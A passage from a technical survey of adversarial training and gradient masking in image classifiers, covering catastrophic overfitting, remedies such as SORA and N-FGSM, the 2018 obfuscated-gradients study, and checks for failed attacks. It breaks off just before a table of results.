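The timing of the reset matters a great deal. On one seed, a threshold of 10 points delayed the reset by one epoch, by which time the averaged weights had also deteriorated, and the run ended at 7.94%. Resetting at a fixed epoch, without monitoring, brought the same seed to 49.99%, which suggests that the averaged weights account for the recovery. But choosing a fixed epoch requires knowing in advance when the collapse will come.

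The method does not fix plain FGSM training, which reached only 38.34% with resets. Four successful runs are also weak evidence of safety, since Pan calculates that they are compatible with a collapse rate as high as 53%. Monitoring would have missed another collapsed run, which kept a PGD-10 accuracy of 59.2% on the held-out images while its accuracy on test images under a 50-step attack fell to 25.6%.

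### Overfitting to one step length

Teymourian and colleagues studied the adversarial images used in training. They attribute epsilon overfitting, in which a network resists a long FGSM step but not a shorter one, to the fixed length of the training step.

With a fixed step of 8/255, the training loss depends on a single point near each image, so the network can lower the loss there without correctly classifying the points in between. Shortly before the collapse, the region that the network labels correctly curves to include both the clean image and the training example. A few batches later, the network misclassifies the space between them. A short FGSM step ends in that space and succeeds, while a longer one passes over it. PGD can also find that space because it takes small steps.

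Once the FGSM step overshoots, it produces training examples with a lower loss than the clean image. Teymourian and colleagues argue that training on these examples distorts the loss surface further, which may cause more overshooting.

They also propose a measure of this distortion, PertAlign, that compares the gradients at the two ends of the attack step $\delta$:

$$\mathrm{PertAlign} = \cos\left(\nabla_x L(h(x'), y),\ \nabla_x L(h(x'+\delta), y)\right), \qquad x' = x + \eta$$

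GradAlign compares the image with a random point nearby, while PertAlign follows the direction that the attacker takes. PertAlign also adds almost no computation, because training already computes the first gradient to build the attack and can get the second by continuing the weight update's backpropagation to the pixels.

For a very small step of length $\alpha$ in a direction $v$, Teymourian and colleagues derive

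$$1 - \mathrm{PertAlign} \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\frac{\|(Hv)_{\perp g}\|^2}{\|g\|^2}$$

where $g$ is the gradient at the start and $H$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the loss. The product $Hv$ gives the rate at which the gradient changes along the step. The part of $Hv$ parallel to $g$ makes the gradient longer or shorter, and the part perpendicular to it, written $(Hv)_{\perp g}$, turns it. PertAlign therefore falls when the gradient turns during the step. A full training step is too long for the formula to be accurate when the surface bends sharply, but the formula does show what kind of curvature lowers the measure.

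In one FGSM training run, PertAlign began to fall at about batch 3,775, and the FGSM and PGD accuracies diverged about 50 batches later. GradAlign fell at the same time as PertAlign, so PertAlign's advantage in that run was that it took less compute. Pan tracked a related cosine, which fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before the collapse. A developer who checks only once per epoch could easily miss either warning.

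### Adapting the step to the curvature

SORA, the training method that Teymourian and colleagues built on this idea, shortens the step when the loss curves. Let $p$ be the sign of the starting gradient $g$, and let $g'$ be the gradient at the end of the step. The slope of the loss along the step is $\|g\|_1$ (the sum of the absolute values of $g$) at the start and $p^\top g'$ at the end. Their ratio $r$ is 1 if the loss is straight. If the loss follows a parabola, its slope falls steadily and reaches zero, where the loss is highest, at a distance of $\alpha/(1-r)$. SORA uses a slightly simpler rule:

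$$\alpha^* = \min\left(\alpha_{\max},\ \frac{\alpha_0}{1 - r}\right), \qquad r = \frac{p^\top g'}{\|g\|_1}$$

If $r$ is 1 or more, the step takes its maximum length. With the recommended settings of $\alpha_0 = 0.02$ and $\alpha_{\max} = 16/255$, the step keeps its maximum length until $r$ falls below about 0.68. It shrinks to about 5/255 if the slope has dropped to zero by the end, and to about 2.5/255 if the slope has fully reversed. Each pixel value then gets its own random step length between zero and $\alpha^*$. SORA estimates $r$ from earlier batches, which avoids an extra gradient calculation.

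The two parts of the method seem to matter on different datasets. On CIFAR-10, the rule gave the maximum length almost throughout, so adaptation probably did little there, and the random lengths more likely kept the network robust. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, the rule kept adjusting the step. Removing the rule lowered PGD-10 accuracy from 45.56% to 17.23%, while removing the random lengths lowered it only to 45.35%. This small drop fits poorly with the claim that variety in the perturbations is essential.

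### Random starts and noise

Researchers still disagree about why random starts help. Teymourian and colleagues cite Andriushchenko and Flammarion's explanation that random starts make the perturbation smaller. For a budget of 8/255, Wong and colleagues recommended starting from a uniformly random point, taking a step of 10/255 and clipping the result to the budget. This works out to an average change of about 86% of the budget per pixel value, compared with 100% for plain FGSM.

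N-FGSM, which de Jorge and colleagues proposed in 2022, counts against this explanation. It draws noise from a range twice as wide, adds a full FGSM step and does not clip the sum to the budget. By the same calculation, the average change is 125% of the budget, and some values change by nearly three times the budget. N-FGSM is still much more stable than plain FGSM, although it should collapse sooner if small perturbations were the whole reason. Teymourian and colleagues suggest that noise works by varying the size and direction of the perturbation, so the network can't fit one fixed step.

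### Changing the shape of the step

A noiseless alternative comes from Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*. They noticed that the collapse is common when the attack has an $L_\infty$ limit but not when it has an $L_2$ limit, and they built steps that lie between the two:

$$\delta_p = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g) \cdot \left(\frac{|g|}{\|g\|_q}\right)^{q-1}, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1$$

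As $p$ goes to infinity, $q$ goes to 1 and the last factor disappears, which leaves FGSM. At $p = 2$, the step is proportional to the gradient itself. Intermediate values of $p$ shrink the changes to pixels with a small gradient.

Mehouachi and Jabari think such pixels cause the problem. They estimate how many pixel values contribute to the gradient with a participation ratio, $\mathrm{PR}_1 = (\|g\|_1/\|g\|_2)^2$. This is 1 if only one value has a nonzero gradient, and $d$, the total number of values, if all contribute equally. The cosine between the gradient and its sign is $\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_1/d}$. Suppose that 307 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image contribute equally and account for nearly all of the gradient. The cosine is then about 0.32, because FGSM also makes full-sized changes to the other 2,765 values, whose gradients are close to zero.

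In their experiments, the participation ratio dropped sharply as the collapse began. This timing fits their account, but it doesn't show that the gradient's concentration caused the collapse.

No fixed $p$ worked in every case. Values of 32 or more delayed the collapse on CIFAR-10 but didn't prevent it, and training on CIFAR-100 already failed at 16. Values of 2 and 4 were stable but gave only 20% to 40% accuracy under 50-step PGD. Mehouachi and Jabari therefore choose $p$ for each image, using a lower value when the gradient is more concentrated.

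Lowering $p$ also shortens the step. If all 3,072 gradient values are equally large, a step with $p = 16$ changes each one by about 61% of $\epsilon$. Some of the extra stability may come from the shorter step rather than the better direction.

On ImageNet with a budget of 6/255, the adaptive version kept 19.79% accuracy under PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts, compared with 17.12% for N-FGSM and 0.08% for plain FGSM. Mehouachi and Jabari took the other methods' results from an earlier paper instead of retraining the models. The method's best AutoAttack result on CIFAR-10, 49.62%, came from a version with a noisy start and an added consistency term, so it doesn't show what a noiseless step can achieve alone.

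### How the remedies compare

A benchmark by Pan and Yao gives a broader comparison, using one protocol for many methods. Pan lists these accuracies under AutoAttack, in percent, for a budget of 8/255:

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.28 | 16.62 | 14.87 |
| FGSM with random start | 43.09 | 21.42 | 16.33 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 | 24.86 | 18.79 |
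| GradAlign | 47.99 | 25.37 | 17.87 |
| Pan's method with resets | 50.45 | 27.15 | 20.47 |
| PGD | 44.33 | 21.44 | 17.04 |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49 | 26.90 | 19.77 |

Plain FGSM does better here than its collapse would suggest because the protocol keeps the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images, and that checkpoint may predate the collapse. Training with a random start is unreliable, as its CIFAR-10 results have a standard deviation of 5.33 points between runs, compared with 0.41 for N-FGSM.

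Without weight averaging, PGD training seems to perform worse than several methods that use less compute. Averaging its weights adds about six points on CIFAR-10, so a comparison can depend heavily on things other than the attack. The time saving is modest on this hardware. PGD training took about two hours, and the fastest of the strong single-step methods took 0.7 to 0.8 hours.

The ranking may not carry over to other images. On PathMNIST, Teymourian and colleagues measured accuracy under AutoAttack of 1.90% for N-FGSM and 35.54% for SORA. They chose the datasets and designed the winning method. However, they searched for better settings for several competitors and found none that worked well on both PathMNIST and the usual benchmarks.

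### Taking the attack out of the network's control

All the remedies so far compute the attack on the network being trained, so a change in its weights can still weaken the attack. Tramèr and colleagues had tried to prevent this in 2017 with Ensemble Adversarial Training, which adds adversarial examples computed on other networks that were trained beforehand and kept fixed. The network being trained can't weaken those examples, so it can lower its loss on them only by classifying them correctly.

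This works because adversarial examples transfer between networks. Single-step examples computed on an ordinary Inception v4 network caused a 36.3% error rate on the adversarially trained Inception v3, compared with 26.6% for examples computed on that network itself. The transferred examples were therefore closer to the worst case than those produced with the network's own gradient. The training mixture still includes attacks computed on the network being trained, and the network can still weaken those.

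Tramèr and colleagues also give a theoretical bound on the error under a future black-box attack, provided that the attack is not much stronger on average than those used in training. Their Inception ResNet v2 model won the first round of a 2017 competition on defences, in which other entrants attacked it without access to its weights. They then released the model, and most of the top entries in the final round built on it. These results support Tramèr and colleagues' claim, which covers only black-box attackers. A white-box attacker can still search around each image for directions that the fixed networks didn't supply.

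### Label smoothing

The more direct way to prevent the network from weakening the attack is to recompute the gradient several times, as PGD training does. The network's gradients would then have to be misleading over a whole sequence of steps. Experiments with label smoothing show how much this helps and reveal another source of masking.

Label smoothing lowers the target probability of the true class from 1 to $1 - \delta$ and shares the rest among the other classes. With ten classes and $\delta = 0.75$, the true class gets 0.25 and the others about 0.08 each. Naseer, Khan and colleagues combined it with single-step training of a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 in *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022). They added random noise of up to six times the budget, then took an FGSM step and clipped the result to the budget.

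Without smoothing, the network's accuracy under 20-step PGD was 0%, which is unsurprising because noise on that scale overwhelms the gradient. If the FGSM step is as long as the budget, the final change agrees with the gradient's sign on only about 58% of the pixel values. When Naseer and colleagues raised $\delta$ to 0.75 and changed nothing else, the accuracy rose to about 75%. They attribute the rise to gradient masking, because smoothing flattens the loss near the training images and leaves the attack with little gradient to follow.

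Their mathematical argument for this is weaker than the experiment. They claim that smoothed labels always produce smaller gradients, but this is false when the network is confident. If the true class has a probability of 0.99, the gradient with respect to its logit has a size of 0.01 with the ordinary label and 0.74 with the smoothed one.

When Naseer and colleagues replaced the single attack step in training with ten, the masking shrank markedly. Label smoothing alone doesn't seem to be enough to cause masking. Pan used label smoothing of 0.4 throughout, and the black-box part of AutoAttack found no errors on those networks that gradient attacks had missed.

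### Masking after multi-step training

TRADES, a widely used method that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, shows that ten attack steps do not always prevent masking. It trains the network to classify clean images correctly and to give similar outputs for nearby images:

$$\min_h \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(h(x), y) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\left(h(x)\,\|\,h(x')\right)\right]$$

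KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the second goal. Ten PGD steps approximate the maximum.

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 with a budget of 8/255. Two runs with identical settings and different random seeds gave these accuracies, in percent:

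| Run | Clean | PGD-10 | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 53.63 | 24.41 | 24.26 | 20.27 |
| Unstable | 55.93 | 28.72 | 12.15 | 10.42 |

Square Attack, the black-box part of AutoAttack, succeeded far more often than white-box PGD on the unstable network, which suggests gradient masking. A developer who compared the two runs by clean and PGD-10 accuracy would have preferred the unstable one. Choosing the best checkpoint within a single run by PGD-10 accuracy, which is common and which Li and colleagues also did, carries the same risk.

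They counted a run as unstable if its PGD-10 accuracy exceeded its Square Attack accuracy by at least 8 points. At $\beta = 3$ and a learning rate of 0.1, all ten runs with batches of 128 images were unstable, as were seven of ten with batches of 256 and none of ten with batches of 512. At $\beta = 1$, every CIFAR-100 run was unstable. At $\beta = 6$, the value the TRADES paper recommends for CIFAR-10, one run in ten was unstable with the smallest batches and none with larger ones. Instability was much rarer on CIFAR-10, with one unstable run in six at $\beta = 1$ and none at higher values. The usual settings are therefore fairly safe, but a developer who lowers $\beta$ to gain clean accuracy may also introduce masking.

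During the unstable phases, accuracy on attacked training images sometimes exceeded accuracy on clean ones, as also happens in catastrophic overfitting. Li and colleagues traced the start of one phase to sudden jumps in the gradient of the KL term, while the gradient of the ordinary loss stayed steady. They inferred that the network had learned to defeat the attack used in training.

Some networks recovered without help. Clean training accuracy dipped briefly, the loss surface became smooth again, and the masking disappeared. Li and colleagues think that a difficult batch had caused a weight update large enough to move the network out of the bad region, and they tried to reproduce this effect deliberately. After each epoch, they estimated how much further the PGD attack could have raised the loss. When the estimate was large, meaning that the attack had stopped short of a maximum, they added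 random noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch. On the seeds that had been unstable, average PGD-10 accuracy fell from 27.6% to 24.5%, and average AutoAttack accuracy rose from 12.9% to 20.0%.

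## The 2018 study that named obfuscated gradients

Networks trained with FGSM or TRADES can learn to mask their gradients, often to their developers' surprise. A defence can also mask gradients by design, whatever the network learns. Athalye and colleagues named this second kind of masking "obfuscated gradients" in 2018, after attacking the defences accepted that year at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of the nine defences they examined relied on it, and their attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly.

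### Which defences they attacked, and under what rules

In a talk on the study, Athalye and colleagues counted 13 defence papers at the conference. Nine claimed to resist white-box attacks without offering a mathematical proof. The study left out two papers with proofs, as well as Ensemble Adversarial Training, which claimed security only against black-box attackers. It included a paper on detecting adversarial examples, although that paper did not propose its method as a defence.

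Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked each defence under the threat model stated in its paper, with the same perturbation budget and the same assumptions about what the attacker knows. A successful attack within these limits would therefore disprove the paper's claim. With a larger budget they could have fooled almost any classifier, but that would not have contradicted any published claim.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner first reproduced the original results using the defenders' own attacks. They then ran their attacks until they converged, which took between 100 and 10,000 gradient steps per image. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they used the whole test set and counted any wrong label as a success. On ImageNet, they used 1,000 random test images and counted an attack as successful only if it produced a randomly chosen wrong label, because confusing two similar classes, such as two breeds of dog, would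 be weak evidence against a defence.

### Masking by design and masking by training

Athalye and colleagues define obfuscated gradients as a special case of gradient masking in which the design of a defence necessarily makes the gradient useless. They contrast this with networks whose gradients come to point the wrong way during training, citing Tramèr and colleagues' work on curvature artefacts. They chose the word "obfuscated" because the defence's creator has hidden the gradient, though not always on purpose.

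Masking by design usually comes from a component that the defender describes in the paper, such as a filter or a source of random numbers, and the attacker can work around it. A curvature artefact comes from the trained weights, so the attacker has no separate component to replace. It may also appear in one training run and not in the next, as happened with TRADES.

The boundary isn't sharp, however, because the study's definition of one kind of obfuscation would also fit a curvature artefact. The definition covers defences made entirely of differentiable operations if following the gradient doesn't maximise the loss.

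The terminology was inconsistent from the start. The published paper calls obfuscated gradients a kind of gradient masking, but in their talk Athalye and colleagues said they were not just gradient masking. They argued that if they were, seven of nine defences would not have relied on them. A blog summary of the paper used both terms for the same defences, first describing most of them as relying on "forms of gradient masking" and then seven of them as relying on obfuscated gradients.

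### Shattered, stochastic and vanishing gradients

Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect. They occur when a defence contains an operation that has no useful derivative, or when it makes the arithmetic numerically unstable. The study's clearest example is thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value $x$ with a row of $l$ zeros and ones:

$$\tau(x)_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x > k/l \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

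With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the value to 0.69 changes nothing, and raising it to 0.71 adds a seventh 1. The derivative is therefore zero everywhere except at the thresholds, where it doesn't exist. The designers were trying to stop the network from behaving almost linearly, not to hide the gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues had proposed this near-linear behaviour as the reason adversarial examples exist.

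Stochastic gradients come from randomness in the defence. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, proposed resizing each image of 299 by 299 pixels to a random size of up to 330 by 330 before classification, then placing it at random on a blank square of 331 by 331. This gives 12,528 possible results. An attacker who computes one gradient learns how to fool the network under only one of them, and the defence will almost certainly transform the next image differently.

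Xie and colleagues tested an attack on a small, fixed set of these patterns, which left 32.8% accuracy on images the network had originally classified correctly. They dismissed an attack on many more patterns as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues found that the smaller attack had overfitted to its fixed patterns. They used expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over fresh random draws at each step, and accuracy fell to 0%. The attack produced its chosen wrong label for every image, even when success required fooling the network ten times out of ten.

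Vanishing and exploding gradients usually come from defences that run a network many times in a row, with each output becoming the next input. Backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of all these steps. If each of 100 steps multiplied the gradient by 0.9, about 0.003% of it would remain, and if each multiplied it by 1.1, it would grow nearly 14,000 times. PixelDefend is one such defence. It uses a PixelCNN, a model that generates pictures one pixel at a time, to replace the input with a more probable picture within the budget. Its designers argued that this should remove the perturbation because adversarial examples are mostly improbable pictures. They dismissed an attack on the whole system because of the vanishing gradients and the amount of computation needed to obtain them.

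Athalye and colleagues attacked PixelDefend with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real defence forwards but computes gradients through a smooth substitute. The attack reduced accuracy from the claimed 46% to 9%.

Some defences obfuscate gradients in more than one way. Stochastic activation pruning (SAP) switches off neurons at random, but it also divides by numbers close to zero, which made the gradients explode. Its designers had tested it only with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues fixed the numerical problem, averaged ten gradients at each step and reduced SAP's accuracy to 0%.

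### Results for the nine defences

The table gives accuracies in percent. Budgets are $L_\infty$ limits on the 0-to-1 scale unless marked otherwise, and 0.031 is about 8/255.

| Defence | Kind of obfuscation | Dataset | Budget | Claimed accuracy | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 50 | 0 |
| Input transformations | Shattered | ImageNet | 0.005 ($L_2$) | Over 60 | 0 |
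| Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | Not proposed as a defence | 5 |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | Single-step test only | 0 |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0.031 | 32.8 | 0 |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 46 | 9 |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 0.005 ($L_2$) | 70 to over 95 | 55 |
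| Adversarial training with PGD | None | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | Claim upheld | 47 |
| Cascade adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 16 | 15 |

The rows shouldn't be read as a ranking, because the datasets differ in difficulty and the budgets differ in size. The $L_2$ budgets are also hard to interpret. For the input transformations, which include JPEG compression and rebuilding an image from patches of clean images, the study's table lists 0.005, but its text gives a root-mean-square change of 0.05.

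Four of the nine papers, those on thermometer encoding, input transformations, random resizing and PixelDefend, also proposed combining their defence with adversarial training. The table shows each defence without adversarial training. PixelDefend combined with adversarial training was no more robust than adversarial training alone.

Of the defences the study broke, Defense-GAN was the only one it broke just partially. Defense-GAN uses a generator $G$, a network trained to turn random numbers $z$ into pictures of digits. To classify an image, it searches for the $z$ whose picture $G(z)$ is closest to the image, then classifies $G(z)$ instead. Its designers attacked it by backpropagating through the whole search. With no limit on the size of the change to the image, they fooled the weakest version 30% of the time and the strongest less than 5% of the time.

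Athalye and colleagues avoided the search by looking for adversarial examples among the generator's own pictures:

$$\min_z \; \|G(z) - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(G(z))$$

The first term keeps the picture close to the original $x$, and the second, weighted by $c$, is low when the classifier gives a wrong label. The attack succeeded for every image, at an average distance from the original 1.46 times that needed against an undefended classifier. With a perfect search, Defense-GAN would leave these pictures unchanged, and its accuracy would be 0%.

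The real search is imperfect and moves these pictures slightly, which is often enough to restore the right label. A separate attack with BPDA fooled the actual system 45% of the time, which is why the table lists 55%. An earlier version of the study listed Defense-GAN at 0% and counted all seven defences as broken, while the published version reports the weaker result for the system as built. The attack behind the 55% also had a fairly large budget. The study divides the $L_2$ distance on MNIST by the number of pixels, so 0.005 corresponds to a total distance of about 4, while fooling an undefended network took only 1.45 on average.

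### Why thermometer encoding weakened adversarial training

*Thermometer Encoding* (Buckman, 2018) reported that combining the encoding with adversarial training raised the best known white-box accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 50.00% to 79.16%. Under the new attack, the combination was 30% accurate, compared with 47% for adversarial training alone, so adding the encoding had made the network considerably less robust.

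The cause was the attack used in training. PGD can't follow a gradient through the encoding, so the designers built a substitute called LS-PGA, which searches over the encoded values, and trained the network on its examples. But LS-PGA was weak. Against a network with thermometer encoding and no adversarial training, it left accuracy at 50% with a budget of 0.031, while the BPDA attack cut accuracy to 1% with about half that budget. The training examples were far from the worst case, so the network learned to resist LS-PGA without becoming robust to better attacks. The encoding had weakened the attack before training began, whereas in FGSM training the network learns to weaken it.

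The original paper contained evidence of the problem. Adversarial examples computed on another adversarially trained network, without access to the target's gradients, reduced accuracy to 67%. The white-box attack reduced it only to 80%, though it should have been stronger.

### The two claims that held

Both surviving defences train on adversarial examples and add nothing that blocks the gradient. Madry and colleagues generated the examples with PGD. Athalye and colleagues believed this defence did not obfuscate gradients because gradient attacks on the network found adversarial examples, though too few to contradict its claimed robustness. Madry and colleagues had also checked for all five warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list.

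*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* cautioned that adversarial training was difficult at the scale of ImageNet, and that training on $L_\infty$ examples gave only limited protection when an attacker measured distance in another way.

The 2018 study upheld the robustness claim for cascade adversarial training because the claim was modest. The method uses an iterative attack to generate adversarial examples on one network, then adds them to the training data of a second. The second network otherwise trains on single-step examples, which take less computation to make. The original evaluation used a strong attack and reported 16% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.015. Ordinary PGD training kept over 70% accuracy at that budget, so the study's confirmation of the claim is no reason to use the method.

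### Slowing the attacker down

Several of the attacked defences had relied on better attacks being computationally demanding or difficult. Athalye and colleagues reject this as evidence of robustness. If an attack takes one second on one defence and ten seconds on another, but finds as many adversarial examples on both, they consider the two defences equally robust. They accept that a threat model may limit what the attacker knows, but see no sense in limiting the attacker to, say, fewer than several thousand gradient steps.

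The argument is that robust accuracy is meant to measure whether an adversarial example exists within the budget, regardless of how long it takes to find. The attacks also needed little computing time in practice. The search among Defense-GAN's own pictures took 50,000 steps per image and still finished in under a minute.

In their talk, Athalye and colleagues said, slightly more cautiously, that "making the attacker think more" is not usually progress. That allows for exceptions, such as a defence that provably takes enormous effort to break, but none of the seven defences came with such a proof.

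### Replies from the defenders

Athalye and colleagues showed their results to the researchers who developed the defences, and they thank researchers from five of the seven attacked projects for discussions. The researchers who proposed the input transformations objected that their defence might be stronger if the attacker did not know exactly how it rebuilds pictures from patches. Athalye and colleagues include this point in a footnote. It is reasonable, but it concerns a different threat model, since the attack assumed knowledge of the procedure.

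The fullest reply came from the authors of the detection method. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, had proposed a score for how quickly the number of neighbours around an image grows with distance:

$$\mathrm{LID}(x) = \frac{k}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log\left(r_k(x)/r_i(x)\right)}$$

Here $r_i(x)$ is the distance from $x$ to its $i$-th nearest neighbour in a batch of images, measured on the network's internal activations. Adversarial examples tended to have higher scores, and a simple classifier trained on the scores could recognise them. When Ma and colleagues tried to produce adversarial examples with low scores, the attack failed on every MNIST image and on at least 95.7% of CIFAR-10 images. They concluded that such examples are difficult to create.

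Athalye and colleagues read the same failure differently. The attack had no limit on distance, so it should have succeeded every time, and they inferred that the search had got stuck. The score depends on which neighbours are nearest, and these change as the image moves, so the gradient computed for the current neighbours is a poor guide. They simply ignored the detector and made adversarial examples that the network misclassified with high confidence. Accuracy fell to 2% at a budget of 0.015, and the detector passed 97% of the examples as normal, compared with 98% of untouched images. (The 5% in the table probably also counts the examples that the detector caught, although the table gives a budget of 0.031.)

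In slides for the conference, Ma and colleagues replied that they had wanted to characterise adversarial examples and were not "proposing a perfect detection method". They also reported new tests on CIFAR-10 networks with batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network. The detector classified 94.02% of images correctly against a high-confidence version of Carlini and Wagner's attack.

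This fairly answers the suggestion that high confidence always defeats the score. It doesn't establish the method as a defence, because the attacks in the new tests were still not adapted to the detector. It also leaves open the main disagreement, which was whether a better search could find low-scoring examples.

Another objection was that the study broke the parts of some defences separately and rarely attacked them in combination with adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues accepted this in their talk, but answered that combining weak defences seldom produces a strong one unless there is an argument that each covers the others' weaknesses.

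The objection applies to random resizing, for example. In *NIPS2017 adv challenge defense*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues describe a contest entry that combined random resizing with a network from Ensemble Adversarial Training and finished second. The study's 0% result is for random resizing alone, so we can infer little about that entry from it. But the contest tested only black-box attacks, so finishing second was no evidence of white-box robustness.

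### Reception and the record since

Athalye and colleagues won a best paper award at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2018, and attacks designed for a particular defence became a standard part of evaluation. Defences continued to fail. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen more from leading conferences, although the designers had tried such attacks on their own work. Carlini, in *yet another broken defense*, later counted over 30 published defences that he had broken.

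The 2018 study's conclusion about adversarial training still holds in 2026, after years of stronger attacks. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, PGD training on CIFAR-10 kept 44% to 50% accuracy under AutoAttack, close to the 47% in the 2018 study.

The reservation about ImageNet also still applies, since Mehouachi and Jabari reported only about 20% accuracy on it in 2025. Some TRADES runs end with masked gradients, so each adversarially trained network still needs its own test.

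## Diagnosis: signs that an attack failed because the gradient misled it

Several checks help show whether an attack missed adversarial examples within the perturbation budget. The easiest ones only require comparing results from attacks the tester has probably already run, while the most thorough require building a new classifier to test the attack on. All of them test for faults in the attack, so they can show that a reported accuracy is too high but can't prove that it is correct.

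### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that a sound attack shouldn't produce.

One sign is that a single-step attack does better than an iterative one. With the same budget, an iterative attack can reach every point that FGSM can, and it can adjust its direction after each step. If it finds fewer adversarial examples, it has probably got stuck, like PGD on the small hump in the one-dimensional example. Accuracy under PGD should therefore be lower than accuracy under FGSM. Comparing the attacks image by image is a stricter test. Suppose accuracy is 60% under FGSM and 50% under PGD, as expected. If FGSM fooled the model on 30 images where PGD failed, PGD missed at least those 30. This check doesn't catch masking that affects only single-step attacks. The adversarially trained Inception v3 network would pass, because the iterative attack on it did far better than the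 single-step one.

One sign is that a black-box attack does better than a white-box one, as Square Attack did against the unstable TRADES network. To check for this, the tester compares accuracy under the white-box attack with accuracy under the strongest available black-box attack. Accuracy under the white-box attack should never be the higher of the two, because a white-box attacker can also use black-box methods.

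One sign is that an attack fails on some images even with no limit on the perturbation. With a budget of 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey picture, so the classifier gives them all the same label. Accuracy under the best attack therefore can't exceed 10% on a test set with ten equally common classes. With a budget of 1, the attacker can replace each image with any other, and accuracy should be zero. Defense-GAN's designers saw this sign when their own unlimited attack mostly failed.

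Random sampling may find adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none. Athalye and colleagues suggest drawing 100,000 or more random points within the perturbation budget. If some of them fool the model, adversarial examples fill a noticeable share of the space, and an attack with a useful gradient should have found one. The relevant count is the number of images that only the random search broke. A count of zero is weak evidence of robustness, because if a share $p$ of the points is adversarial, $n$ draws miss them all with probability $(1-p)^n$. With 100,000 draws and one adversarial point in a million, that probability is about 90%.

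Finally, the attack may not improve with a larger budget. Every change within 4/255 is also within 8/255, so a sound attack can't do worse with the larger budget, and Athalye and colleagues expect it to do much better if the increase is large. The tester should plot accuracy against the budget and check that it falls to zero. A small rise in accuracy may only mean that the step size was wrong, but the attack still missed adversarial examples it could have found.

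### Plotting the loss around an image

A plot of the loss surface sometimes shows why an attack failed, whereas the warning signs can show only that it did. To make the plot, the tester computes the loss at a grid of points on a two-dimensional slice of input space through the image, as Tramèr and colleagues did. A 51-by-51 grid takes 2,601 runs of the classifier for each image.

The first direction is normally the one that the attack followed. Plotting along the sign of the gradient at the image shows the surface that an FGSM step crosses. For iterative attacks, a better choice is the line from the attack's starting point to its final point, which Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues used in *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021). The second direction depends on what the tester wants to learn. A random direction is neutral, but among thousands of dimensions it will probably miss whatever the attack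 missed. If the tester already has an adversarial example from another model or a better attack, the direction towards it shows what the attack missed by following the gradient.

A plateau in the loss surface means that the gradient is close to zero, as in defensive distillation. Spikes about as wide as one attack step mean that the gradient changes from step to step and is a poor guide to where the loss rises overall. Pintor and colleagues found frequent fluctuations of this kind in k-WTA, a defence that keeps only the strongest activations in each layer. A single dip or hump at the image, with a smooth surface beyond it, suggests a curvature artefact. If the surface looks different each time the tester computes it, the defence is random.

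A plot can miss a small artefact. If a tester plotted the one-dimensional example at 21 evenly spaced points from −0.031 to 0.031, the line would look almost straight, with a slight flattening in the middle where the slope appears to be about 0.1 instead of −2. The plot should therefore include a close-up much narrower than the budget. A surface plot also covers only two directions, so a smooth surface doesn't rule out adversarial examples elsewhere.

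Curves of the loss along an attack's path have similar limits. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded them for two networks trained on PGD examples of small clothing pictures, one with a budget of 0.1 and the other with 0.2. Under attacks with a budget of 0.1, the networks had similar average final losses, 0.388 and 0.440, and similar accuracies, 72.98% and 75.26%. At a budget of 0.2, their accuracies were 8.35% and 68.24%. Durgule concludes that such curves don't measure robustness, but similar curves are expected at a budget where the accuracies are also similar. The experiment does show that the loss within one budget is a poor guide to the loss beyond it.

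Durgule also measured the cosine similarity between successive gradients at the start of the attack. It averaged 0.758 in the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 in the network trained at 0.2, which was more accurate at both budgets. A network with an unstable gradient may therefore still be robust. However, Durgule measured accuracy only with PGD, so gradient masking could account for some of the second network's lead.

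### Replacing the gradient with noise

A more direct check is to run the attack again with random numbers in place of the gradient. If the attack does about as well, the gradient was giving it no useful information.

Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, used this check on purifiers, which are defences that try to clean an image before the classifier sees it. Their purifiers compress each image and reconstruct it, in the hope that the compression discards the adversarial change. The researchers attacked the purifier and an ImageNet classifier together, using white-box PGD with 400 steps on 5,000 images. For one compression model, Hyperprior, they repeated the attack with a random vector in place of the gradient through the compression model. These are the accuracies in percent:

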